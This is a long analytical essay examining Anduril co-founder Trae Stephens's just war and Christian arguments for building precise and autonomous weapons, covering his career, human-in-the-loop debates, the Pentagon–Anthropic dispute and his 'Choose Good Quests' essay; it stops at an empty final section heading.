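# Trae Stephens on faith, just war and building weapons at Anduril

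## Trae Stephens, Anduril and the basics of just war theory

Trae Stephens is an American technology investor and the co-founder and executive chairman of Anduril Industries, a California company that makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers and the software that links them. He is also a partner at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Since 2018 he has argued in essays, talks and podcast interviews that building weapons for the United States and its allies is good work, and that a Christian can do it with a clear conscience. Much of his case draws on just war theory, a mostly Christian tradition about when a state may go to war and how its soldiers must fight. He also argues that capable people have a duty to work on hard, important problems, and that being able to produce weapons cheaply and in bulk helps a country deter attack.

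### Career

Stephens grew up in Ohio and at first wanted to be a foreign correspondent. In *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, an Arena interview from mid-2026, he traces the ambition partly to a family trip to the Gaza Strip when he was in eighth grade, where his father did construction work and his mother volunteered at a school for the deaf. The attacks of September 11, 2001 came during his last year of high school, and he turned from journalism to government service.

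He studied Arabic and security at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, then worked briefly in the US intelligence community. He worked in computational linguistics, building software to match Arabic and Persian names, according to the Federalist Society's speaker biography *Trae Stephens*. Matching these names is a problem for analysts because one name can have many spellings in the Latin alphabet. He told Arena that the agencies attracted the right people during the Cold War, but that the supply of talent has since dried up.

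From there he joined Palantir, a data-analysis company with roots in intelligence work, as an early employee, and later moved to Founders Fund. According to Lazarus (2026) in *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*, Stephens spent three years looking for a defense startup worth backing and found none. In 2017 he co-founded Anduril with Palmer Luckey, Brian Schimpf, Joseph Chen and Matt Grimm. Luckey had already sold Oculus, his virtual-reality company, to Facebook. Schimpf, another Palantir veteran, is Anduril's chief executive.

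The founders wanted investors, rather than the Pentagon, to pay for development. Usually the Pentagon writes the requirements for a weapon, and a defense prime (a large contractor such as Lockheed Martin, which sells major weapons directly to the government) develops it under contract. Anduril would design products first and then offer them for sale more or less finished. Anduril started when many engineers in Silicon Valley wanted nothing to do with the military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees pressed their company to drop Project Maven, an AI contract with the Defense Department.

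That mood has changed, and so has Stephens's position. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the conversation, reported that Donald Trump, then president-elect, met him in November 2024 to discuss changes to the US military. Stephens speaks as an interested party because he chairs Anduril, whose work he defends, and is a partner at a firm that has invested in it.

### What Anduril makes, and how large it is

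Anduril began by selling sensor systems for surveillance, reconnaissance and counter-drone work, including a "smart wall" for the southern US border. The basic unit is the Sentry tower, which carries several kinds of sensor because cameras, infrared and radar each miss things. Software called Lattice combines their signals and picks out what matters. In a conversation on a16z, the podcast of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Schimpf described Lattice as the company's core investment. The founders expected battlefields to fill with cheap autonomous machines and sensors, and somebody would have to make sense of all the information.

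Anduril introduced its first weapon in the fall of 2022, according to New York News Alert's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), a repost of New York magazine's introduction to a podcast interview. The weapon was a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then flies into it and explodes. When Stephens first made the case for defense work in print, in 2018, Anduril sold watchtowers and equipment for stopping drones. Since late 2022, his arguments have had to apply to a company that also sells lethal weapons.

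The range is now wide. Stephens described much of it to Arena:

- Fury is an uncrewed jet meant to fly with crewed fighters. The pilot assigns it a mission, and the aircraft has enough autonomy to carry the mission out without remote control.
- Barracuda is a low-cost cruise missile.
- Dive-XL is an autonomous submarine the size of a school bus. It can carry sensors for finding mines and other submarines, or torpedoes.
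- Seabed Sentry is an underwater version of the watchtower, which sits on the sea floor and passes on what it detects.
- EagleEye is a headset that gives soldiers a display of their surroundings. It grew out of an Army program that Anduril took over from Microsoft.

In October 2026 Anduril added Steelfin, an interceptor missile that it might eventually produce in Europe, according to Defense News' *US arms firm Anduril could make interceptors in Europe, executive says* (2026).

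Anduril took in about $2.2 billion in revenue in 2025, roughly double the year before. In May 2026 it raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026) reported. *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) described discussions in July that would have put the company in the same class as Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. In October Anduril let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $90 billion, a figure it confirmed to CNBC, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026).

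Some of this is still planned. Lazarus credits the company with Arsenal-1, a five-million-square-foot drone factory in Ohio, but Stephens told Arena that Anduril would grow from 800,000 square feet to that size over the next five or six years. He expected the first Fury aircraft to leave the Ohio line in the summer of 2026.

### Where he has made his case

Stephens has written little. On August 8, 2018, the Washington Post published "Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military", an op-ed he wrote with Luckey. Luckey announced it on his website in *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, where he told technology companies that they would often have to pick sides.

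The other main text, *Choose Good Quests* (Stephens and Wagner, 2022), is about work in general. It argues that talented people do wrong when they waste themselves on trivial projects. Markie Wagner is the founder of Delphi Labs, a research and advisory firm in applied AI. The online magazine Pirate Wires published the essay on November 24, 2022, soon after Anduril announced its first weapon. The body of the essay mentions Anduril in one sentence, as an example of a rich founder's worthwhile second career. It doesn't discuss theology or the ethics of war.

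Stephens discusses those subjects in interviews. The earliest long one is *Welcome to AI Warfare*, an episode of the podcast On with Kara Swisher released on February 20, 2023, in which Swisher, a journalist, asked him about drones in Ukraine and the ethics of the border wall. He later discussed just war theory and his faith at length on The Generalist, a business podcast. That episode dates from 2025 or later, because it also covers the headset program, whose handover Microsoft and Anduril announced in February 2025. He also gave a long interview on The Shawn Ryan Show, a podcast hosted by a former Navy SEAL.

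Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory, & Peter Thiel* is one of four interviews with Anduril's founders. It mentions a visit by Pete Hegseth, who took over the Pentagon in 2025, so it dates from that year or later. The Arena interview followed the May 2026 funding round. In early June 2026, Stephens spoke with the actress Gwyneth Paltrow on the podcast of her wellness company, goop. Pirate Wires (2026) treated the meeting as a comic clash of cultures, but according to the episode's description in Audible's *Anduril Founder Trae Stephens on Our Modern Defense System*, Stephens discusses how he reconciles his Christian belief with working in the weapons industry.

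Stephens makes the religious case mostly in speech, so any single sentence of it is limited evidence of what he thinks. He phrases the same thought differently for different hosts and quotes figures from memory. Editors tidy what he says (Arena edited its transcript for grammar and clarity), and transcribers mishear it. The Generalist's episode notes, for example, misspell IVAS, the Army's name for the headset program, as "IVAX". A claim that he repeats to several interviewers is decent evidence of his views, but a striking phrase that he uses only once may not reflect a considered position. Some of the hosts are also admirers, and Arena's introduction calls Anduril's original bet prophetic.

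### Just war theory

Early Christians disagreed about whether a believer could ever fight, and just war theory grew out of the view that sometimes he could. Its first major source is Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa who died in 430. He discussed war in letters, polemics and biblical commentaries but never wrote a treatise on it. Stimson (2026) gathered his main remarks for *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, a lecture published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

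Augustine's best-known statement on war is in a letter to Boniface, a Christian and a Roman general. "Peace should be the object of your desire," he wrote, and a commander should wage war only out of necessity, to obtain peace. By this standard, a ruler with an army, a real grievance and a sensible plan can still do wrong if he is moved by revenge or a wish to dominate. Augustine also held that only the supreme authority in a state may decide on war, and he described just wars as those that avenge wrongs, such as a state's refusal to return what it has seized.

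Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, put these thoughts in order. In the *Summa Theologica* he set three conditions for a just war, and a war has to meet all of them:

1. Legitimate authority. Only the sovereign responsible for the common good may declare war, so a private militia may not, however good its cause.
2. Just cause. The people under attack must deserve it "on account of some fault".
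3. Right intention. Those who fight must aim at "the advancement of good, or the avoidance of evil".

For both men, a just cause looked more like punishment than self-defense. Later Catholic teaching is narrower. The modern Catechism, which Stimson quotes, speaks of "legitimate defense". It requires that the aggressor's damage be lasting, grave and certain, that other means of stopping it have failed, that fighting have serious prospects of success, and that it not produce worse evils than it removes. Several of these tests go back to Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, and Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist.

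All the conditions so far concern the decision to go to war. Writers now call this half of the theory *jus ad bellum*, roughly "right to go to war". The other half, *jus in bello*, "right in war", covers how people fight once a war has begun. Despite the Latin, the two labels became standard only in the twentieth century. The halves are separate tests. An army defending its country against invasion can commit atrocities, and an invading army can follow every rule of conduct while serving a criminal cause.

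Two rules of conduct matter most for weapons. Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, allows soldiers to aim attacks at combatants and military objects and forbids them to aim at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a proper target, when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive for the concrete military advantage that he expects. Commanders have to make this judgment beforehand, on what they know. (The Catechism's last condition is also a kind of proportionality, but it weighs a whole war, where the rule of conduct weighs one attack.)

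A commander who aims at a rocket launcher parked beside an apartment block satisfies discrimination, because the launcher is a military object. But if his only bomb is a large one, he expects it to kill forty residents, and the enemy can replace the launcher by evening, the strike violates proportionality. With a much smaller warhead and the residents out of the building, he could probably attack lawfully. If he instead aims at the apartment block itself, hoping to frighten the city into surrender, he violates discrimination. This is true even if only one person dies and the city does surrender, because no military gain makes civilians a permissible target.

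The difference between killing civilians on purpose and killing them as a foreseen side effect rests on the principle of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas's discussion of self-defense. A person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, he intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not his means of reaching the good one, and he has a proportionate reason for allowing it. The commander who wants to terrify the city needs residents to die, but the plan of the commander who aims at the launcher works just as well if they all happen to be out.

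Not all Christians accept the theory today. Pope Leo XIV, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of May 2026, wrote that it "has all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and, given modern weapons and artificial intelligence, "is now outdated". Stimson replies that the abuse of a doctrine does not refute it, and that the remedy is to apply its conditions strictly and before the decision to go to war rather than after. That seems logically right, but it doesn't quite address the pope's practical worry that governments keep finding that their own wars meet the conditions.

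The tradition also has a gap where weapons manufacturers like Stephens are concerned. Aquinas addressed sovereigns, and the rules of conduct bind the people who order and carry out attacks. A manufacturer does neither, and none of the classical conditions covers which weapons he may build or to whom he may sell them. Stephens has to connect the theory to his work himself, and when he explained it to Sourcery, he did so mainly by pointing to accuracy.

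## The just war argument for precise and autonomous weapons

Stephens gets through just war theory quickly. It took up about three minutes of an 87-minute episode of The Generalist in May 2025, and about as long in his interview with Sourcery. He brings it up readily enough, though, that Fortune (2026) called him the only person its reporter had ever met who casually invokes Augustine on the subject. Put in order, his remarks to Sourcery make roughly this argument:

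1. Pacifism is possible only inside a state with a monopoly on violence, so someone has to be ready to use force.
2. Just war theory tells those people how to use force ethically, chiefly through just cause and discrimination.
3. Weapons became more and more lethal until the atomic bomb of 1945. Since then they have become more accurate.
4. Autonomy continues that trend and takes people out of "dull, dirty, dangerous" jobs.
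5. Building precise, autonomous weapons can therefore serve justice.

He doesn't name proportionality in these remarks, but he seems to have it in mind when he speaks elsewhere of avoiding "unnecessary casualties".

### Pacifists without a state

"You can't be a pacifist without a government monopoly on violence," Stephens told Sourcery. Taken literally, this is false. Christians had no friendly government for most of their first three centuries, and the Roman state at times killed them for their religion. Some of their leading writers, including Tertullian and Origen, still held that a Christian must not kill. In 295 a Roman governor in North Africa executed a recruit named Maximilian for refusing to serve. The Anabaptists, from whom the Mennonites descend, renounced the sword in a confession they adopted at Schleitheim in February 1527, and by the end of May the authorities had burned its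 main author, Michael Sattler.

Stephens may be making the weaker claim that pacifists can last as a community only if other people fight for them. Celsus, a pagan critic of Christianity, made this argument in the second century, complaining that if everyone behaved like the Christians, the emperor would stand alone and barbarians would overrun the empire. Origen replied that Christians helped the emperor by praying for him, and that God would protect Rome if all Romans converted. Celsus is hard to answer without Origen's confidence in divine protection. The later history of the peace churches also gives him some support. When the Russian state collapsed and armed bands raided the Mennonite colonies of southern Ukraine in 1918 and 1919, some colonists formed self-defense units, against their church's teaching.

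The argument requires only the weaker claim. Even the Anabaptists at Schleitheim accepted that God had given rulers the sword to punish the wicked, and denied only that Christians could wield it. But the weaker claim justifies only police and some means of repelling an invasion. It doesn't settle how many missiles a country should buy or which governments should have them.

### Augustine and just cause

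Stephens presents just war theory as Augustine's work and discrimination as one of its main principles. Augustine never laid down a general rule protecting civilians. He told the general Boniface to show mercy to defeated and captured enemies and to keep promises made to them. The protection of civilians as a class came later, from church councils that began to shield peasants and clergy in the late tenth century, from canon lawyers and from Vitoria. Augustine could also be permissive about tactics. He wrote of Joshua's ambush at Ai that in a just war, it makes no difference to justice whether one wins openly or by ambush.

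Augustine cared far more about motive, which Stephens leaves out. If Stephens wants to cite Augustine as an authority, he has to ask why the governments that buy from Anduril go to war, and a better missile has no bearing on their reasons.

His account of just cause is further from the just war tradition. He told Sourcery it was a matter of "how good is the information" and whether an action will solve the problem at hand. In the tradition, just cause depends on whether the people under attack have done a wrong that warrants force. A state with perfect intelligence about a neighbor's army and complete certainty of victory would still have no just cause if it only wanted the neighbor's oil. Good information can't provide a just cause, though it helps a government find out whether it has one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons that did not exist. Stephens's version makes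 just cause look like something that could be improved by better sensors, which Anduril sells.

Stimson calls the tradition a restraint on power. On that view, the theory should sometimes rule out going to war. Stephens treats it more as a specification for a good weapon, which is the part an engineer can act on. Pope Leo XIV's judgment that the theory is outdated is partly a complaint about this kind of use, in which people keep the theory's vocabulary but no longer use it to reject wars.

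### Did lethality peak in 1945?

Stephens told Sourcery that after the atomic bomb, humanity decided "I don't think we want to do this" and has been climbing back down the ladder ever since. But the nuclear buildup continued for about another forty years. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb a thousand times as powerful, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 megatons, more than three thousand times the Hiroshima yield. The world's stockpile grew until about 1986, when it reached some 70,000 warheads.

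His account is right on two points. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and warheads did eventually shrink, partly because missiles became more accurate. The distance at which a blast can crush a hardened target grows with the cube root of the yield, so a missile that lands twice as close can do the same job with one-eighth the yield. This is evidence of a link between accuracy and restraint. But the same accuracy made it possible to destroy missiles in their silos, which gave both sides a reason to fear a surprise first strike and may have made war more tempting.

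The trend in conventional weapons is clearer. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the trend depends on who is fighting. Stephens complained to Kara Swisher in 2023 that "dumb artillery" in Ukraine was cratering farmland and killing civilians, according to the excerpt in New York News Alert.

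### Precision and total harm

Stephens's favorite example of precision is the American strike that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul in 2022. The missile carried no explosive, and nobody else was hurt. Eleven months earlier, in the same city, an American drone crew fired an accurate missile at a car that they believed belonged to an Islamic State bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Both missiles hit where their operators aimed them, but the crew in the earlier strike was wrong about who was in the car, and guidance systems can't correct that kind of mistake.

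Total civilian harm also depends on how many strikes a military carries out. If a new weapon halves the average harm per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half. *Ethics, Technology & War*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, says drones and autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage but could also lead to more conflict by making it politically easier. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, goes further and argues that wars become more unjust as soldiers get farther from the violence, because people who think of their weapons as surgical stop weighing what they do.

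In the American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, and estimated that the strikes under Obama killed between 384 and 807 civilians. The increase fits the worry that precise weapons are easier to order, but precision may not have caused it, since the number of available drones also grew and Obama had policy reasons for preferring them. Drones also may not have raised the total number of deaths, because a ground war in the same places might have killed many more people.

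AI now also affects how targets are chosen. According to GZERO Media (2026), language models could let the US military process five times as many targets a day. If strikes rose in proportion, the harm per strike would have to fall by more than 80 percent for total harm to decrease. Militaries don't strike every target they process, so this is an upper bound on the reduction that precision would have to achieve.

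pastormiles, in *Who Bears the Sword*, a pastor's newsletter, makes the objection against Palmer Luckey's promise of more discriminating weapons. The pastor cites a tempo of thirteen thousand targets in thirty-eight days, at which discrimination "stops being something a human can actually perform", and a strike in which a system that could in theory have told a school from a barracks failed to. The figure works out at about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. That sounds damning, but a hundred teams working in parallel would have only three or four targets each. The number of people who check each target, and how long they get, matters more than the headline rate. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already move faster than humans can authenticate, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,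 critics warn*, reported.

The evidence supports Stephens's claim that precise weapons can spare civilians in a given strike. But he hasn't shown that they reduce the harm of war as a whole, and there is some reason to think they encourage more war.

### What autonomy adds

Most of the evidence above is about accuracy, and a case for precise weapons isn't automatically a case for autonomous ones. People chose Zawahiri as a target and decided when to fire. Stephens himself told Swisher that a Predator drone is really a crewed aircraft whose pilot holds a joystick thousands of miles away, whereas "real autonomy" lets one mission manager run many machines at once. On this description, the main benefit of autonomy is scale, though it can also help accuracy, for example when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

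The claim about dangerous jobs is stronger, and Stephens is right to count fewer dead soldiers as a clear good. But under just war theory, soldiers should accept some danger for the sake of civilians, for example by sending a patrol to look inside a house instead of shelling it. Underwood, a philosopher and retired Army colonel, wants this duty to accept proportionate risk to carry over into warfare by AI agents. Machines could make the duty easier to fulfill, because a cheap drone can fly up to the window and wait, even if it gets shot down. Commanders would decide whether to use drones that way or to hit more houses.

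### Who decides to kill

Writers on autonomous weapons usually distinguish three levels of human control. With a human "in the loop", the weapon can't attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time.

In 2023 Stephens firmly supported human control over decisions that could involve lethal force. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions," he told Swisher, so that an accountable person is behind each one. He said Altius, Anduril's first weapon, works this way, with the operator looking at the target through the drone and then switching it from surveillance to attack.

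His description of Fury to Arena in mid-2026 is harder to classify. He said a pilot in an expensive jet wants cheaper aircraft that he can tell to "go out and find me the thing and shoot at it". One pilot might give missions to as many as twenty of them, and they would send back the information he needs to make decisions. The pilot might approve every shot, or he might approve only the mission while the aircraft decides when to fire. In the second case Fury would be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, one that can select and attack targets without further human action. Stephens was explaining air combat, not stating a policy, and enemy fighters over open sea raise fewer problems of discrimination than people in a town. Still, it is hard to see how one pilot could give each of twenty aircraft the attention an Altius operator gives one drone.

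American policy permits either reading. The central rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in January 2023 to affirm its commitment to autonomous weapons, as Fortune (2023) reported. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

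Officials often describe the policy as stricter than that. Pete Hegseth said in spring 2026 that the United States doesn't let AI make lethal targeting decisions, according to Tarabay, Tiron and Judson (2026). Yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The two statements are compatible only if everyone agrees on what counts as a targeting decision. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there isn't even agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

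The rules may tighten. A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval doesn't make them law. But in June Donald Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

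### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought openly over who sets these limits. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified military networks since July 2025, and the military had used it in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted no such restrictions. On February 27 the talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Anthropic later sued.

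Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI wasn't yet good enough to use in autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). This objection is narrower than a moral ban because it would no longer apply once the systems were reliable enough.

Luckey answered that the government, not companies, should decide, according to Angelo (2026). Stephens was more conciliatory. In *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together*, an essay published in The Free Press on March 30, he wrote that the next American century will require the two "to govern and build together". A few months later he told Arena there were "misunderstandings on both sides". He said technology companies wrongly believe they can act with relative impunity, and the government wrongly believes it doesn't need them. He thought the gap had already narrowed.

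That may be good diplomacy, but it doesn't address the dispute itself, which was over whether a supplier may write a limit on the use of weapons into its contract. The limit Anthropic wanted is close to the one Stephens told Swisher in 2023 that he wanted. His view that legitimate force belongs to the state points toward Luckey's answer. But if a human in the loop is a moral requirement, as he suggested to Swisher, a manufacturer has some reason to insist on it even when the customer objects. Stephens also has a large business with the government, which makes neutrality convenient for him.

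### Should a machine ever decide?

Religious critics mostly don't base their case on reliability. *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, accepts that AI may find legitimate targets and analyze intelligence faster than any soldier. But it asks AI companies to insist that a human authorize deadly force, because when killing is tragically necessary, humans must do it and answer for it. This directly challenges Stephens's fourth premise, since even a perfectly accurate machine would not meet that requirement. The objection does not apply to Altius as he described it.

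Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Leo's encyclical adds that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". In remarks published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, a speaker agreed with that line but questioned how it applies to soldiers, who are sometimes tired, scared and angry, and who bear the moral responsibility for what they do in that state. If AI could help them judge better at the worst moment, it seems perverse to withhold it. Ramos (2026), who fought in Afghanistan with a Ranger platoon in 2009, argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, while acknowledging in the title how badly it can fail.

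The roboticist Ronald Arkin drew the opposite conclusion from the same weaknesses. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he proposed a weapon with an "ethical governor", a software component that blocks any attack that would break the laws of war as its programmers had encoded them. Such a robot has no fear and no comrades to avenge, and it needn't shoot first to protect itself. Arkin's standard was whether it could follow the rules better than human soldiers, who often break them. If it could, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a better argument for autonomy than the one Stephens gives, because it addresses the machine's choices as well as its aim. Its weak point is proportionality. Besides recognizing a tank, which is a problem of perception, the robot would have to judge whether destroying it is worth three civilian lives, and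 there is no agreed formula for that value judgment that programmers could encode.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), argue that even a machine that never broke a rule would lack something, because it can't act for moral reasons. This is close to Augustine's concern with intention. A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that an artillery shell has no intentions either, and that we judge the intentions of the person who fired it. That answer works well when the person knew roughly what the shell would hit, but less well when a commander sends out a machine that days later picks a target he never considered.

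Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that machines could come to fight too fast for people to respond. He asked how anyone would then control escalation or end the war. Even if each machine obeyed every rule about targets, together they could start a war between two countries that neither government had chosen, and just war theory requires a legitimate authority to make that choice.

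Stephens acknowledges the problem of blame. He told Swisher that people accept soldiers' mistakes because they can hold the soldiers responsible. "If a machine makes a mistake, like, who do you blame for the mistake?" he asked. He wondered whether it would be the manufacturer, but did not answer. The usual answer is the commander who chose to use the weapon. That is fair if the manufacturer has honestly told the commander how often the weapon fails and in what conditions. Otherwise, a good part of the blame belongs to the manufacturer.

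## The duty to do important work, and Christian faith in Silicon Valley

Just war theory can at most permit Stephens's work. In *Choose Good Quests* he and Markie Wagner go further and argue from duty. They write in the vocabulary of video games, but the argument underneath is fairly orderly:

1. A good quest makes the future better than the world today. A bad one improves little or makes things worse.
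2. Quests also run from easy to hard. An easy quest has a well-understood playbook, while a hard one is complicated and will probably fail. Most of the good quests still open are hard, and the hard ones matter far more.
3. Everyone has a "player card" of skills, resources and powers. Only people with exceptional cards have a real chance at hard quests.
4. When such people spend their lives on something trivial, humanity loses what they might have achieved.
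5. The most capable people therefore have a moral duty to take on good, hard quests.

Stephens and Wagner use nuclear fusion as an example to explain the player card. The world loses nothing if someone with no knowledge of physics, money or contacts ignores fusion, and that person would do better at something else. But a gifted nuclear physicist with money and a good network who opens a tiki bar in Bali wastes a chance to advance fusion that almost nobody else has.

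Their main case study is Facebook, whose 2012 stock market debut made dozens of executives rich and famous overnight. PayPal's founding team had already set an example by starting and funding a generation of important companies. In this account, most of the Facebook alumni went into venture capital or built derivative software.

The comparison leaves out Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. His later company makes task-management software, which Stephens and Wagner single out for scorn. But he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given hundreds of millions of dollars of his Facebook fortune to charities that prevent malaria and other diseases. Paying for bed nets is an easy quest, since the method is well understood, and it has probably done more good than most hard startups.

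### What the test leaves out

Stephens and Wagner don't give enough support for the step from lost benefit to moral duty. The idea that comfortable people can do wrong by omission is respectable; Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can prevent something very bad with little sacrifice ought to do it. But a fusion company can take a decade of someone's life, and Stephens and Wagner don't say how much they think people should sacrifice.

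A bigger problem is that they judge quests by results and set no limits on means. Their list of history's good quests puts "the discovery of America" next to penicillin and Normandy. The arrival of Europeans brought conquest and epidemics that killed most of the people who already lived there. A defender could reply that the world is better off today, and that would settle the matter under the definition. Anyone applying this test to weapons has to bring in rules about permissible killing from elsewhere, such as just war theory.

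The essay mentions Anduril in only one sentence, in a list with Sam Altman's work at OpenAI and a carbon-removal company. That sentence shows that Luckey was rich and chose to do something difficult, but not that Anduril's work is good.

The criticism of investors is awkward for Stephens, who is one. Stephens and Wagner call it a bad quest to sell a startup and then become a venture capitalist who competes with peers for a share of popular deals. One more investor adds little, because the company would have raised the money anyway. Stephens can answer that he also co-founded Anduril, and that the essay makes an exception for investors whose money decides whether an important company survives. But in Faith Driven Entrepreneur's *Entrepreneurs Who Create their Own Category with Trae Stephens of Founders Fund*, a podcast interview from about 2019, he said founders tend to come to his firm because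 of its brand. Founders who can attract a famous firm can often raise money elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to engineers. Joining Anduril in 2017, when many of them wouldn't consider defense work, probably made more difference than joining it in 2026.

### An engineer with two job offers

Suppose an engineer who writes control software has offers from a company that makes interceptor missiles and a company that makes insulin pumps. Both jobs are hard and suit her skills equally well, so she can't use the scale of difficulty or the player card to choose between them. She has to work out which job makes the future better.

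Suppose her work on the pumps would save 50 lives over her career. If a major war would kill 500,000 people, her work on the missiles would save as many lives on average by lowering the chance of the war by one in ten thousand. That isn't absurd for a good engineer on an important weapon. But the rival country might respond by building more missiles, or by attacking before the interceptors were ready. If her work raised the chance of war by the same amount, it would cause 50 deaths on average instead. Stephens and Wagner give her no way to tell which is more likely.

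Her choice depends on whether this company's weapons, in the hands of the governments that buy them, make war less likely or less deadly. If she believes they do, and that soldiers can use them justly, she can reasonably put the missile job first; otherwise she should build pumps. Stephens believes the weapons have this effect and argues elsewhere that they do so through deterrence, but the essay doesn't include that premise.

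### Project Maven and picking sides

Stephens and Luckey had offered technologists a more direct reason in their 2018 op-ed, telling them to pick a side. That spring, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that about 4,000 employees signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war". A dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

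In Fox Business' *Technology companies shouldn't snub the military*, Stephens described a serious competition with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea over defense technology, "something that we really have to win", and said only a marginal number of tech employees opposed working with the military. The numbers support the second claim. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty signed the letter.

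He and Luckey were also right that refusing has consequences. If American engineers refuse to build weapons while an authoritarian state can compel its engineers to build them, the refusal helps that state. But the Google employees weren't proposing to help China. A person can want the United States to prevail and still object to a particular program or war, as millions of Americans did over Iraq.

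How much a refusal matters also depends on who does the work instead. Palantir, Stephens's former employer, later took over much of the Maven work, so the protest kept Google out of the program without ending it. This makes refusal look less useful for stopping a weapon, and it makes it harder to claim that the country suffers whenever one company says no.

Google has since become more willing to do military work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter against the deal, but management did not back down. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs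 had weakened workers, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize. So the change at Google is poor evidence that Stephens and Luckey persuaded its engineers.

### Do engineers answer for their weapons?

Aaron Fichtelberg of the University of Delaware argues in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry* (2006) that most engineers bear "second order responsibility" for what armies do with their products. He compares it to the guilt of an accessory, who gives material help to the person who commits the crime. Engineers have to answer for the company they choose to work for, including its customers, and for the kinds of weapons they develop. An employer's instructions are no excuse, just as superior orders have been no excuse for soldiers since the Nuremberg trials.

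Fichtelberg also argues that an engineer who designs a perfectly normal weapon isn't responsible if someone later uses it against civilians. This seems fair for a rifle or an ordinary shell, but it is harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because their designers partly decide in advance what the machine will treat as a target. If a drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the fault may lie in the design even if nobody misused the drone.

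He also worries that arms companies respond to markets, whose demands may not match what a country needs. He cites the Crusader howitzer, which lobbyists fought to keep although many experts thought the country no longer needed it. A company building such a weapon could be on a very hard quest that isn't a good one.

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle for the Soviet army after being wounded in the war against Germany, and it went on to arm insurgents and child soldiers around the world. In 2012, aged 92, he wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church to ask whether he, as a believer, was to blame for the deaths his rifle caused. A church spokesman later said that the church supports people who make weapons to defend their country. Fichtelberg's limit would probably excuse Kalashnikov too, but engineers today have less of an excuse because they know how far a cheap, mass-produced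 weapon can spread.

### The theology of building

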